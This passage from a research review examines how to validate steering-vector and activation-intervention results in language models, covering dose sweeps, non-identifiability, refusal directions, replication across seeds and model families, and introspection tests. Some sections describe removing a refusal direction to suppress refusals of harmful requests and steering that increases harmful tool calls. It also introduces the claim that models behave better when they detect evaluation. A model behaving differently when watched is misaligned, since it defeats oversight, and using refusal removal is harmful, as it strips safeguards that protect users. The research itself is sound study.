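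Researchers should choose the strength of an edit on one set of data and report its effect on another. If they test six strengths independently at the 5 percent level, an edit that does nothing has a 26 percent chance of appearing to work at one or more of them. Jung and colleagues corrected for testing two directions at each strength but not for testing six strengths, although their results at strengths 16 and 32 would survive that correction. They also chose OLMo because steering had worked there in a pilot, and reused the pilot's 30 random seeds among the final 100. Chawla and Dhiman selected their neuron and doses in exploratory rounds but used new prompts for the final comparison. At a dose of 0.3, steering the selected neuron gave scores between 2.6 and 3.0 for distance on a five-point scale, compared with 1.2 to 2.0 for three random neurons and about 1.1 without steering.

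## Building the same intervention in different ways

A dose sweep tests one vector at many strengths, so any flaw in the vector is present at every dose. Researchers can learn more by building the edit in other ways. If the model uses a variable, edits built from different examples, by different methods and in opposite directions should all have the effects the variable implies, even though each has its own side effects.

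Suppose two researchers study the original verb network. One compares plural persons with singular things. "The pilots" minus "the key" is (4, 0), which combines the change in number, (2, 2), with a change in kind, (2, −2). The other compares plural things with singular persons. "The keys" minus "the pilot" is (0, 4), which combines the same change in number with the opposite change in kind. Both vectors raise the score by 4, and kind can't explain this shared effect because one vector moves toward persons and the other toward things.

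Agreement between two edits is weaker evidence if both could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an edit has a 20 percent chance of changing the verb even if the network ignores number. If two such edits go wrong for unrelated reasons, both will change the verb only 4 percent of the time. If they share a flaw, both may change it 20 percent of the time. In this example both researchers used plurals that end in "s", so their agreement can't show whether the verb changed because of number or spelling.

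### Vectors that behavior cannot tell apart

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from its effects on behavior. Let J be the matrix that describes how fast each logit changes as each unit of the activation changes. For a small edit, adding αv changes the logits by about αJv. If later layers ignore a direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

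J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

The vector v plus any multiple of v₀ therefore has the same effect on every logit as v alone, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The verb network has a single output, the sum of its two units, so J is the row (1, 1) and the ignored direction is (1, −1). The vectors (2, 2), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (12, −8) all raise the score by 4. A researcher who sees only the scores can't tell that (2, 2) is the one that changes only number. A second output that depends on kind, such as a preference for "who" over "which" equal to h₁ − h₂, would distinguish the four vectors, because they change it by 0, 4, −4 and 20.

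How large this problem is in a real model depends on how many directions its later layers ignore, and the evidence on this is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions along which they varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treated the rest as ignored. But later layers may respond strongly to a direction along which natural activations hardly vary. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't reveal more than 199 directions of variation, so the method would classify at least 90 percent of the dimensions in either model as ignored, whatever the later layers did. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that later layers ignore the directions with little variation.

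Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested behavior directly by building steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and adding a random perpendicular vector to each. On 100 new prompts, the addition changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. In another experiment, however, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers that scored those traits, but greater variance would normally shrink a difference measured in standard deviations.

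Later layers responded to the random vectors even though trait scores changed little. When the random vector was as long as the steering vector, adding it changed Qwen's logits by 0.85 to 1.05 times as much as steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasize that this change was only 0.67 to 0.73 times the distance between the logits under steering and the logits under an unrelated random vector. Geometry alone predicts a ratio like this. The distance between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times the length of either, so if later layers respond equally to both, the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The experiments therefore support the narrower conclusion that a trait score cannot single out one vector, though the full set of logits might.

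Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of building a vector: averaging the differences between paired examples, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions. Two vectors that both leave sentiment unchanged would also produce similar scores, so similar scores are evidence that the methods agree only if each vector is first shown to move the score away from its unsteered value.

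### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can also succeed without revealing how the network works. In the original method, the map to new coordinates is always a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any function that has an inverse. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

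- The possible inputs form a list, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because every input has its own activation, a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. The activations of the two inputs determine which inputs they are, and therefore what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The map can then return an activation that makes the network give that answer, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

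With a nonlinear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached near-perfect interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task, even though they couldn't solve it. With rotations, accuracy followed the models' actual ability more closely and came close to perfect only once the models were fully trained.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names that were not in its training data, it failed.

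Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make this kind of generalization central to their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to older philosophical arguments that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map does give control over the output, but they argue that this explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new situations. The maps that the theorem relies on are contrived and hard to learn, so they are unlikely to help with that. Simpler maps can do better, and Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict models' behavior on new versions of a task.

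Restricting the map does make a good fit harder to achieve, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation is right. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can connect a property of the input to an output that the property doesn't normally influence. The verb network is enough to demonstrate this. Describe each activation by two new coordinates:

a = (h₁ − h₂)/2 and b = h₂

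The first coordinate is 1 for persons and −1 for things, so it looks like a variable for kind. In these coordinates, "the key" is (−1, 0). Replacing its first coordinate with that of "the pilot" gives (1, 0), which converts back to (2, 0), the activation for "the pilots". The verb changes to "are" although both subjects were singular, as if kind controlled the verb. The map ties a change in kind to a change in number. A check for off-distribution activations would miss this because the edited activation is natural.

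The researchers trained a map of this type, a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, in the language model Pythia-1B. Swapping one coordinate made the gender of a singular subject affect whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb, although English has no such rule.

They then studied a more believable variable in Llama-3.1-8B, whether adding the last digits of two numbers carries a one. Copying this variable's value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and the trained map often produced such changes. But removing the two coordinates left the model's accuracy on additions at 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent without the edit. The researchers note that other components might have compensated. The same signal could also change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry variable would not explain.

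Another reason for caution is that, in both cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. In a map trained on actual number agreement, the two directions could line up.

### Adding a direction and removing it

The addition experiment shows why researchers should pair an edit that produces a behavior with one that removes its supposed cause. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, both for refusal of harmful requests and for what it calls general refusal, which occurs when a prompt instructs the model to refuse everything.

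A single direction for harmful requests passed both tests: adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. The researchers built directions in three ways: from averages, with PCA, and with a related method that doesn't subtract the average first. All three worked in Qwen, and all but PCA worked in Llama.

For general refusal, even five directions were not enough. In Llama, adding more directions built from averages stopped helping after about three, and removing them failed to suppress refusal. In Qwen, removing the directions reduced refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The directions for harmful requests were also little help against general refusal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of refusal have different structures and that general refusal is more complex.

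But the two sets of directions also came from different points in the text. The researchers recorded activations for harmful requests at the end of the request, before any reply, and activations for general refusal at the end of a finished reply. Their comparison therefore varies two things at once, and the difference in recording position could account for much of the result.

### The text that supplies the activations

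*Where Steering Signals Come From* isolates that second choice. The researchers changed only the source text and the tokens from which they took activations, and kept the methods for building and adding vectors the same. They tested three models and 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing. For every combination, they searched over layers and strengths and reported the best success rate, so the figures show how well each source works under favorable settings.

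| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The directions for harmful requests resemble the top entry in the "last token" column, and those for general refusal resemble the two below it. So general refusal may have been hard to control partly because its directions came from a poor source. A fairer comparison would use activations recorded just before the reply in both cases, with harmless requests given with and without an instruction to refuse.

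The table also shows why one failed construction is weak evidence against a variable. A researcher who averaged activations over finished answers might conclude that a model has no usable direction for a trait, while another steers the same model successfully with a vector taken before the answer. Activations from before the answer also contain the question and the chat format, so *Where Steering Signals Come From* recommends subtracting the activation produced by a matched prompt that has the same ending but lacks the target instruction.

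### Separating meaning from answer letters

Many researchers build steering vectors from multiple-choice questions, in which the desired answer is also a particular letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the answer from its letter. They used questions about whether a behavior was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat was expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer.

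They built vectors with CAA while A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. A vector for "expected" should favor whichever letter now means expected, while a vector for "C" should still favor C. The table shows how far steering shifted the models' preference toward the target's original letter and toward the letter that now has the target's meaning, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

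| Meaning of A, B and C | Shift judged by original letters | Shift judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

The vectors seem to control social judgment very well with the original assignment, but they mostly follow the letters after reassignment. However, in a larger test that also shuffled the option order and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with digits, the vectors followed meaning more than the original labels in Qwen, though not in the other three models. On a different set of questions, about whether actions are bad, OK or good, the vectors followed meaning under every reassignment.

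Information about the answer letters entered the vectors through the prompt. When Gao and colleagues took activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the effect on the original letters fell by 98.3 percent. The last token before the answer is a good source for steering vectors, but in a multiple-choice prompt it therefore also carries information about the letters. They traced 96.3 percent of the letter effect to a component with only 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length. Removing this component didn't make the rest of the vector follow meaning any better, so it didn't leave a clean vector for social judgment.

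Inference-time intervention, which adds directions to selected attention heads instead of the residual stream, gave the same misleading result. Averaged across the three models where it worked with the original letters, its effect followed those letters more than meaning under all five reassignments. If Gao and colleagues had tested only the original letters, the two methods would have seemed to confirm each other, but they agreed because both were derived from prompts with the same letters.

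A vector's measured effect can also depend on the answer format. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors on Llama 2 and found that the refusal vector strongly shifted multiple-choice scores toward refusal but did not detectably increase refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free text but did not raise the multiple-choice score.

### Choosing constructions whose errors differ

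Using several methods is not enough if they all learn from the same examples. It is better to list the ways an edit could succeed without acting on the intended variable, then choose a second construction that avoids the most likely of these.

| Likely error | Constructions that share it | Construction that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector contains the final "s" of plural nouns | Averages over two lists of regular nouns | Average over pairs like "man" and "men" |
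| The vector favors an answer letter | CAA and inference-time intervention on the same questions | Average over all assignments of letters to answers |
| The vector records the style of finished text | Averages over two sets of answers | Activation just before the answer |
| The search links two unrelated directions | DAS from two random starting points | Difference between averages |

The method in the last row would expose the false "kind" variable in the verb network. The map made kind appear to control the verb. But "the pilot" minus "the key", a vector built without reference to the verb, is (2, −2), and adding it to "the key" leaves the verb at "is". When a vector is a difference between averages, the examples may also differ in something else, but that weakness is unrelated to the search.

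Researchers should judge whether two versions of an intervention agree by comparing their effects on several outcomes, not the directions of their vectors. The vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) are perpendicular, yet they have the same effect on the verb. They have opposite effects on the choice between "who" and "which", so the change in kind is a side effect. Averaging the two vectors gives (2, 2) and cancels the change in kind, but it would not cancel the final "s", because both vectors contain it.

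If one construction works and another fails, the researcher has to check whether the second could have shown the effect, for example by running a positive control or by removing duplicate copies of the information at the same time. Leaving the failed construction out of the report would make the results look more consistent than they were.

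## Repeating the test across layers, training runs, models and research teams

Getting the same result from different versions of an edit in one network doesn't show that other networks work the same way. Researchers have to repeat the experiment to find out, and what they learn depends on whether they change the layer, training run, model or research team.

| What changes | What a repeated result supports |
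|---|---|
| The prompts | The effect is not an accident of the first sample |
| The site, within one network | The network carries the information in more than one place |
| The random seed of training | This architecture and training data tend to produce the mechanism |
| The model family | The mechanism does not depend on one developer's design and data |
| The research team | The result does not depend on the first team's code or unreported choices |

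A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a second team reruns the code on the same model and gets the same numbers, that doesn't show whether the result holds in other models. Repetition also doesn't remove a flaw that every version shares, such as building the vector only from plurals that end in "s".

### New prompts and neighboring layers

The easiest way to repeat a test is with new prompts, but they have to be new to the researchers as well as to the fitting procedure. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) tested whether a model's activations reveal that the first token is about to become an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of the model's attention without mattering much to the prediction. An expanded set of prompts for Qwen3 gave a strong result, but Yang and Song had already examined 128 of those prompts in an earlier check. On the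 remaining 372, the activations still seemed to help predict a sink two layers ahead, but the confidence interval included zero.

Repeating an edit at the next layer is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both layers belong to the same residual stream. Suppose a layer receives the stream h and adds f(h) to it. If the researcher adds αv before the layer, the stream after it is

h + αv + f(h + αv) = [h + f(h)] + αv + [f(h + αv) − f(h)]

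The first bracket is the unedited residual stream after the layer, and the last is the layer's response to the edit. If that response is small, the result is almost the same as adding αv one layer later, so the two experiments test nearly the same intervention. Finding the same effect at ten neighboring layers therefore doesn't amount to ten independent confirmations.

Disagreement between neighboring layers is also hard to interpret. In GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Yang and Song changed the singular values of the activations, which measure how widely the tokens' activations spread along each of a set of directions. An edit just after layer 10 strengthened sinks in later layers. Edits after layer 8 or 9 produced a change at layer 10 that was at least as large and kept 96 to 100 percent of its intended component. But the intervening layers had rotated the change as a whole, leaving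 it with a cosine of only about 0.65 or 0.81 with the direct edit, and its effect on the next layer shrank sharply or reversed.

Testing a site where the hypothesis predicts a different result is more informative. If layers after layer 20 no longer use the subject's number at "hall", patching it before that point should change the verb, while patching it later should have no effect.

### Networks trained from other seeds

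The random seed of a training run sets the network's starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can reach the same behavior in different ways. One run might produce the original verb network and another the rewired one. Patching at "hall" would change the verb in the first network but not the second, and both results would be correct. The second result would refute the claim that networks trained this way use the number at "hall", but not the claim that the original network does.

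Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the more general claim also needs a definition of "the same mechanism". The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, because the layer adds their outputs together. A finding about head 9 in layer 9 of one network therefore says nothing about head 9 in layer 9 of another. Trott proposes five ways in which components of different networks might correspond:

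- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they lie in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- Development: they appear at the same point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights.

Only the first is strictly necessary. Trott expects a function to recur if it helps the network predict the next token, which is the task it was trained on, and if researchers can define it in terms of tokens instead of human concepts. By that standard, a head that looks up an earlier word is a better candidate than a variable for sycophancy.

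Trott tested a very simple case, 1-back heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one. The study used nine seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token at 16 points in training. At every size, strong 1-back heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. Their location was less regular than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed.

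The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The shared timing is better evidence, although all the models were trained on the same data. Trott found that a pattern of attention recurred but did not intervene on the heads, so whether they play the same role in the models' predictions is still untested.

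Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, repeated interventions across seeds. Kim trained small language models with two separate stacks of layers, one that stores the context and one that reads it to predict the next token. Most of the main models had two seeds. Kim counted an effect's size as replicated if both seeds gave the same sign and the larger effect was at most 1.5 times the smaller. The table gives one example of each outcome. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, and the "previous-token heads" are the three context heads that attend most to the preceding token.

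| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | What repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss on copyable tokens without the previous-token heads (24-layer model) | 0.150 | 0.124 | Sign and size |
| Rise in loss without the last context layer (24-layer model) | 2.26 | 0.56 | Sign only |
| Random sets of three heads, out of 100, that did at least as much damage as the previous-token heads (12-layer model) | 0 | 7 | Not the statistical result |

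The last context layer clearly matters in both runs, but its effect varies too much between them for a single figure to be reliable. In a larger model with 327 million parameters, removing the previous-token heads raised the loss by 0.081 with both seeds, while removing the last context layer raised it by 0.47 with one seed and 0.11 with the other. The failure in the bottom row is mild. With seed 2, the chosen heads still did more damage than 93 of the 100 random sets, but this was not enough to pass after Kim's correction for multiple tests.

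Agreement between two seeds is weak evidence that an effect's sign is consistent. If the sign were random, two seeds would still agree half the time, whereas nine would all agree only once in 256 times.

### Other model families

Layers in different model families have no common numbering, so researchers have to decide which sites correspond. One solution is to try every layer in every model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) did this for function vectors and task vectors. A task vector is an activation recorded on a prompt that contains worked examples, and it replaces the model's activation at one layer. The study tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks such as naming antonyms, capitals or translations. The original studies had covered only a few models.

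For each combination of model and task, they compared the steered model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples. The table shows in how many combinations steering recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
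| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

For the middle row, Da Silva and colleagues searched over the layer, the strength and the number of attention heads used to build the vector. About a quarter of the combinations still did not recover half of the accuracy. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and which models were easy to steer depended on which of the two methods was used. Additional training after pretraining made function vectors work better on average but task vectors work worse.

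The number of heads matters because the mechanism proposed for function vectors is that a few heads carry the information about a task. In GPT-J, one of the models in the original study, adding heads stopped helping after about ten. In a version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads.

Da Silva and colleagues found evidence that the assumptions behind these methods don't generalize across models. They draw the broader conclusion that the assumptions are flawed, but a few heads may still carry the task in GPT-J. They compared the models' architectures but found no pattern that would predict where the methods work.

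### Carrying an intervention from one model to another

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) transferred an edit from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, rather than rebuilding it in each model. They studied directions associated with harmful tool calls, in which a model proposes to use outside software to carry out a harmful request. They gave both models the same harmless prompts, fitted a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's, and applied that map to the directions.

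Bonás and colleagues chose the layer separately in each model, by how well a probe there predicted harmful calls. The chosen layers were about 81 and 98 percent of the way through the two Llama models, and 62 and 50 percent of the way through the two Ministral models. Relative depth would therefore have been a poor guide to where the probes worked best. They note that an intervention may work best at a different layer.

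The transferred direction reduced harmful calls by 35 percentage points in the larger Llama model and by 8 in the larger Ministral model. The larger Qwen model proposed almost no such calls to begin with, so a reduction could not be tested there. Reversing the edit to make harmful calls more frequent produced effects of 4 to 76 points across the three models.

Random directions changed the rate by less than 2 points. But in the test that raised the rate, a direction built from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points in the larger Llama model, compared with 27.5 points for the transferred direction. Some of the shuffled-label effect may come from overlap between the two directions, as in SteerCheck, but the result still leaves little reason to attribute the transferred direction's effect to what it represents in the smaller model.

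A successful transfer shows that a linear map preserved enough of the direction to influence behavior. It doesn't show that the two models recognize harm by the same computation. It also isn't a fully independent replication, because the researchers tuned the strength on the larger model's behavior. In a separate test within single models, directions built from prompts in one language usually also worked in four others, though sometimes less strongly. In the smaller Llama model, the average reduction was 44 points in the language used to build the direction and 20 points in the others.

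### Another team's attempt

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled them with the help of a language model, and steered the model by strengthening or weakening individual features. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet's internals, so they used Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available autoencoders, which have 32,768 features per layer.

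The basic findings replicated. A feature in layer 18 labeled as coffee-related responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, and weakening it removed coffee from a text about Swedish breakfasts.

Other features did not match their labels or responded oddly to steering:

- A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead.
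- Features with exactly the same label in layers 6, 19 and 29 responded to different words and had different effects on the output.
- A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6. At 8 the grammar began to break down.

These examples show that a feature's label doesn't reliably predict what steering with it will do, but because they were selected, they can't show how often labels fail. The odd results at particular strengths are weaker evidence than the result for the layer 29 feature, because the model chose its words partly at random and the researchers used only one random seed. Another seed might have produced tennis at a strength of 1.

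The replication by Ronge and colleagues involved a different team, model and autoencoder from the original study. Its successes are more convincing because they held despite all three changes. Its failures are harder to explain, since they might come from the method itself, the much smaller set of features or the automatic labels. Other failed replications, such as those of results on introspection, can be ambiguous in the same way.

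Another team can also find mistakes in the original analysis. Da Silva and colleagues reexamined DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by favoring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. They found that its developers had scored answers with numbers that were not proper log-probabilities, which could favor an answer because of its length. The developers had reported that DoLa raised the first Llama model's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.41 to 0.64. With corrected scoring, it rose to 0.52. On a stricter measure, how often the model ranks the right answer first, DoLa helped two of the ten models tested, made no difference to five and hurt three.

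### Fixing the design before the test

Anyone who repeats an experiment in a new model has to choose the site, strength and outcome measure again. Trying many combinations and reporting only the best turns the replication into a search. Suppose an edit's true accuracy is 50 percent at every setting, and we test each setting on 50 word pairs. A single result will typically be off by about 7 points, but the best of 100 independent results will be around 68 percent.

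Real settings overlap, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. But for a model with 32 layers, Da Silva and colleagues searched 2,048 settings per task and scored each on 50 word pairs. This bias favors the methods they tested, so the failures in their table are more convincing than the successes.

Preregistration prevents this kind of search by having the researcher record the hypothesis, design and analysis before seeing the results. A frozen design works similarly, but the researcher makes the choices in a pilot and keeps them fixed for a test on new data. Layers and heads don't correspond between models, so the researcher often can't name the exact site in a new model in advance. The researcher can instead fix the rule for choosing the site and apply it to data not used in the final test.

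Bonás and colleagues used one set of scenarios to build the directions, another to choose the layer, a third to choose the strength and a fourth to measure the effect. However, they had seen results on the fourth set earlier in the project, and they acknowledge that testing on it again is not an independent replication.

After a pilot with six prompts found a much larger effect at layer 10 than at layer 9 of GPT-OSS, Yang and Song fixed the layer, direction and strength of the edit. They also fixed the outcome, the average strength of the sink in layers 11, 13 and 15. They then ran the test once on 30 new prompts, with 64 random directions of equal size for comparison. The edit had the predicted effect on all 30 prompts. The evidence that this direction is special is weaker, because about two of the 64 random directions had an effect at least as large (two-sided p = 0.046).

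The test confirmed the pilot on new prompts in the same model, but not a prediction carried over from another model. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, moving the activations toward the state that normally comes shortly before a sink weakened later sinks, whereas the edit in GPT-OSS strengthened them. The signs of these effects are not directly comparable, because Yang and Song built the GPT-OSS direction differently, from prompts with strong and weak later sinks. In all three models, a learned change to the singular values affected later sinks more than most random changes did, but the sign of the effect did not repeat.

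Even when the intervention stays the same, researchers can change the analysis until they get the result they want. In one of Kim's 12-layer models, intervening on 65 of 100 comparison sets of heads did at least as much damage as intervening on the previous-token heads. After Kim excluded heads in layer 1 from the comparison, none did. Excluding them is defensible because every later layer builds on layer 1, so damage there may impair the model generally. But Kim added the exclusion after the original measurements, so reports the results both with and without it.

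A plan fixed in advance can also be impossible to carry out. Yang and Song's rule for building a direction required some prompts in which a sink was about to form and others in which it was still far off. New sets of prompts for GLM-4 and Qwen3 did not contain enough of both. Yang and Song left those two models without a result rather than regroup the prompts until the test became possible.

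## Two tested claims: introspection and awareness of being evaluated

Researchers have applied many of these tests to two claims about large language models. The first is that a model can notice and report what is happening in its own activations. If this is true, developers could learn something by asking models about themselves. The second is that a model represents whether it is being evaluated and behaves better when it represents the situation as a test, in which case good behavior in a test might not last outside it.

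### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A model's statements about itself are hard to check because it can imitate the many people in its training text who describe their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), who works at Anthropic, avoided this problem by creating the internal state before asking about it. Lindsey recorded Claude models' activations just before they answered requests like "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector for each of 50 concepts.

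The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a concept vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the requirement that the report come first, a model steered toward "bread" could write about bread and then infer the injection from its own text.

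The yes-or-no question has a similar purpose. A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model could correctly answer "What are you thinking about?" without any self-monitoring. But there is no obvious reason why the vector should make "yes" more likely.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best settings, a layer about two thirds of the way through the network and a strength of 2 or 4. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials, so their true rate of false reports is probably below 3 percent. The 20 percent figure may be slightly inflated because it is the highest result from a search over layers and strengths, but guessing can't explain it. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and models with only pretraining never succeeded more often than they made false reports.

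Lindsey also varied the experiment to test simpler explanations.

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no" | No increase in "yes" |
| The model may talk about any concept if it detects nothing | 18% detection in 50 trials |
| Random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | 9% detection in 100 trials |
| Reversed concept vectors at strength 4 | About as effective as concept vectors |
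| Asking only whether the model is experiencing anything unusual | "Yes" rises from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggest introspection |

The first result is evidence against a general push toward "yes". The second makes it less likely that the model says "yes" only as a way to start talking about bread. The results for random and reversed vectors are harder to reconcile with the idea that the model reads the content of its thoughts, because these vectors have no known meaning and the words that the model claimed to notice followed no pattern. These results suggest that the model can detect unusual activations without identifying what they represent.

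Lindsey proposes anomaly detection as one possible mechanism. Naming the right concept needs little further explanation, because the vector is still active while the model answers, which makes the concept's name more likely.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is better evidence for introspection. Lindsey asked models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into their reply. When then asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the vector for that word into the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often. Injecting it during the follow-up question did not have this effect.

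Unedited models disown such words, so this experiment concerns something models normally do. The vector may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so the model could find the word plausible without using an earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Attempts to find the ability in other models

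An independent researcher tried the injection test on Llama-3.1-405B, one of the largest open-weight models, and had no successes in 400 trials. At low strengths, the model wrote coherently but never mentioned the concept, while at high strengths it named the concept but its text became incoherent. The vectors therefore influenced the output, but no strength produced a coherent and correct report.

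The 400 trials covered only two concepts, love and text in capital letters, at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt. If the right strength gave a 20 percent success rate for both concepts, the chance of all 40 trials at that strength failing would be about 1 in 7,500, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result. But success varies a lot between concepts, and these two may be hard for Llama. The researcher also used a compressed version of the model. The result is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently large assistant model can pass the test, but it is only weak evidence about Claude.

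A model may also hold information about an injection that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied the injections in its written answers, but converting activations from earlier layers directly into word scores revealed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

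With the better prompt, the model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts was present, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Answers based only on detecting that something was unusual would carry no information about which concept it was, so this result is evidence that the model has some access to the concept's content. But that access need not involve self-monitoring, since attention also carries information about ordinary words from earlier in the text.

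Evidence about the mechanism strengthens the case for introspection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false reports across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered as the assistant character created by post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They traced detection to features that respond to the injection and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". This mechanism is more specific than a general tendency to say "yes", but an anomaly detector could work the same way.

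### Edited activations or an unusual prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that Lindsey's two kinds of trial can't distinguish a model that detects edits from one that detects anything unusual. They added a third kind, in which the prompt itself pushes the model toward a concept by telling it that it is obsessed with that concept.

| Trial | Is the model's state unusual? | Did the researcher edit activations? |
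|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No |
| Concept injected | Yes | Yes |
| Concept pushed by the prompt | Yes | No |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed a version of Lindsey's test that allowed only two answers, "injection" or "nothing". But they also often answered "injection" when the prompt had been manipulated instead. That mistake is understandable, because "nothing" didn't describe what had happened well either.

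When the researchers added prompt manipulation as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result, also failed.

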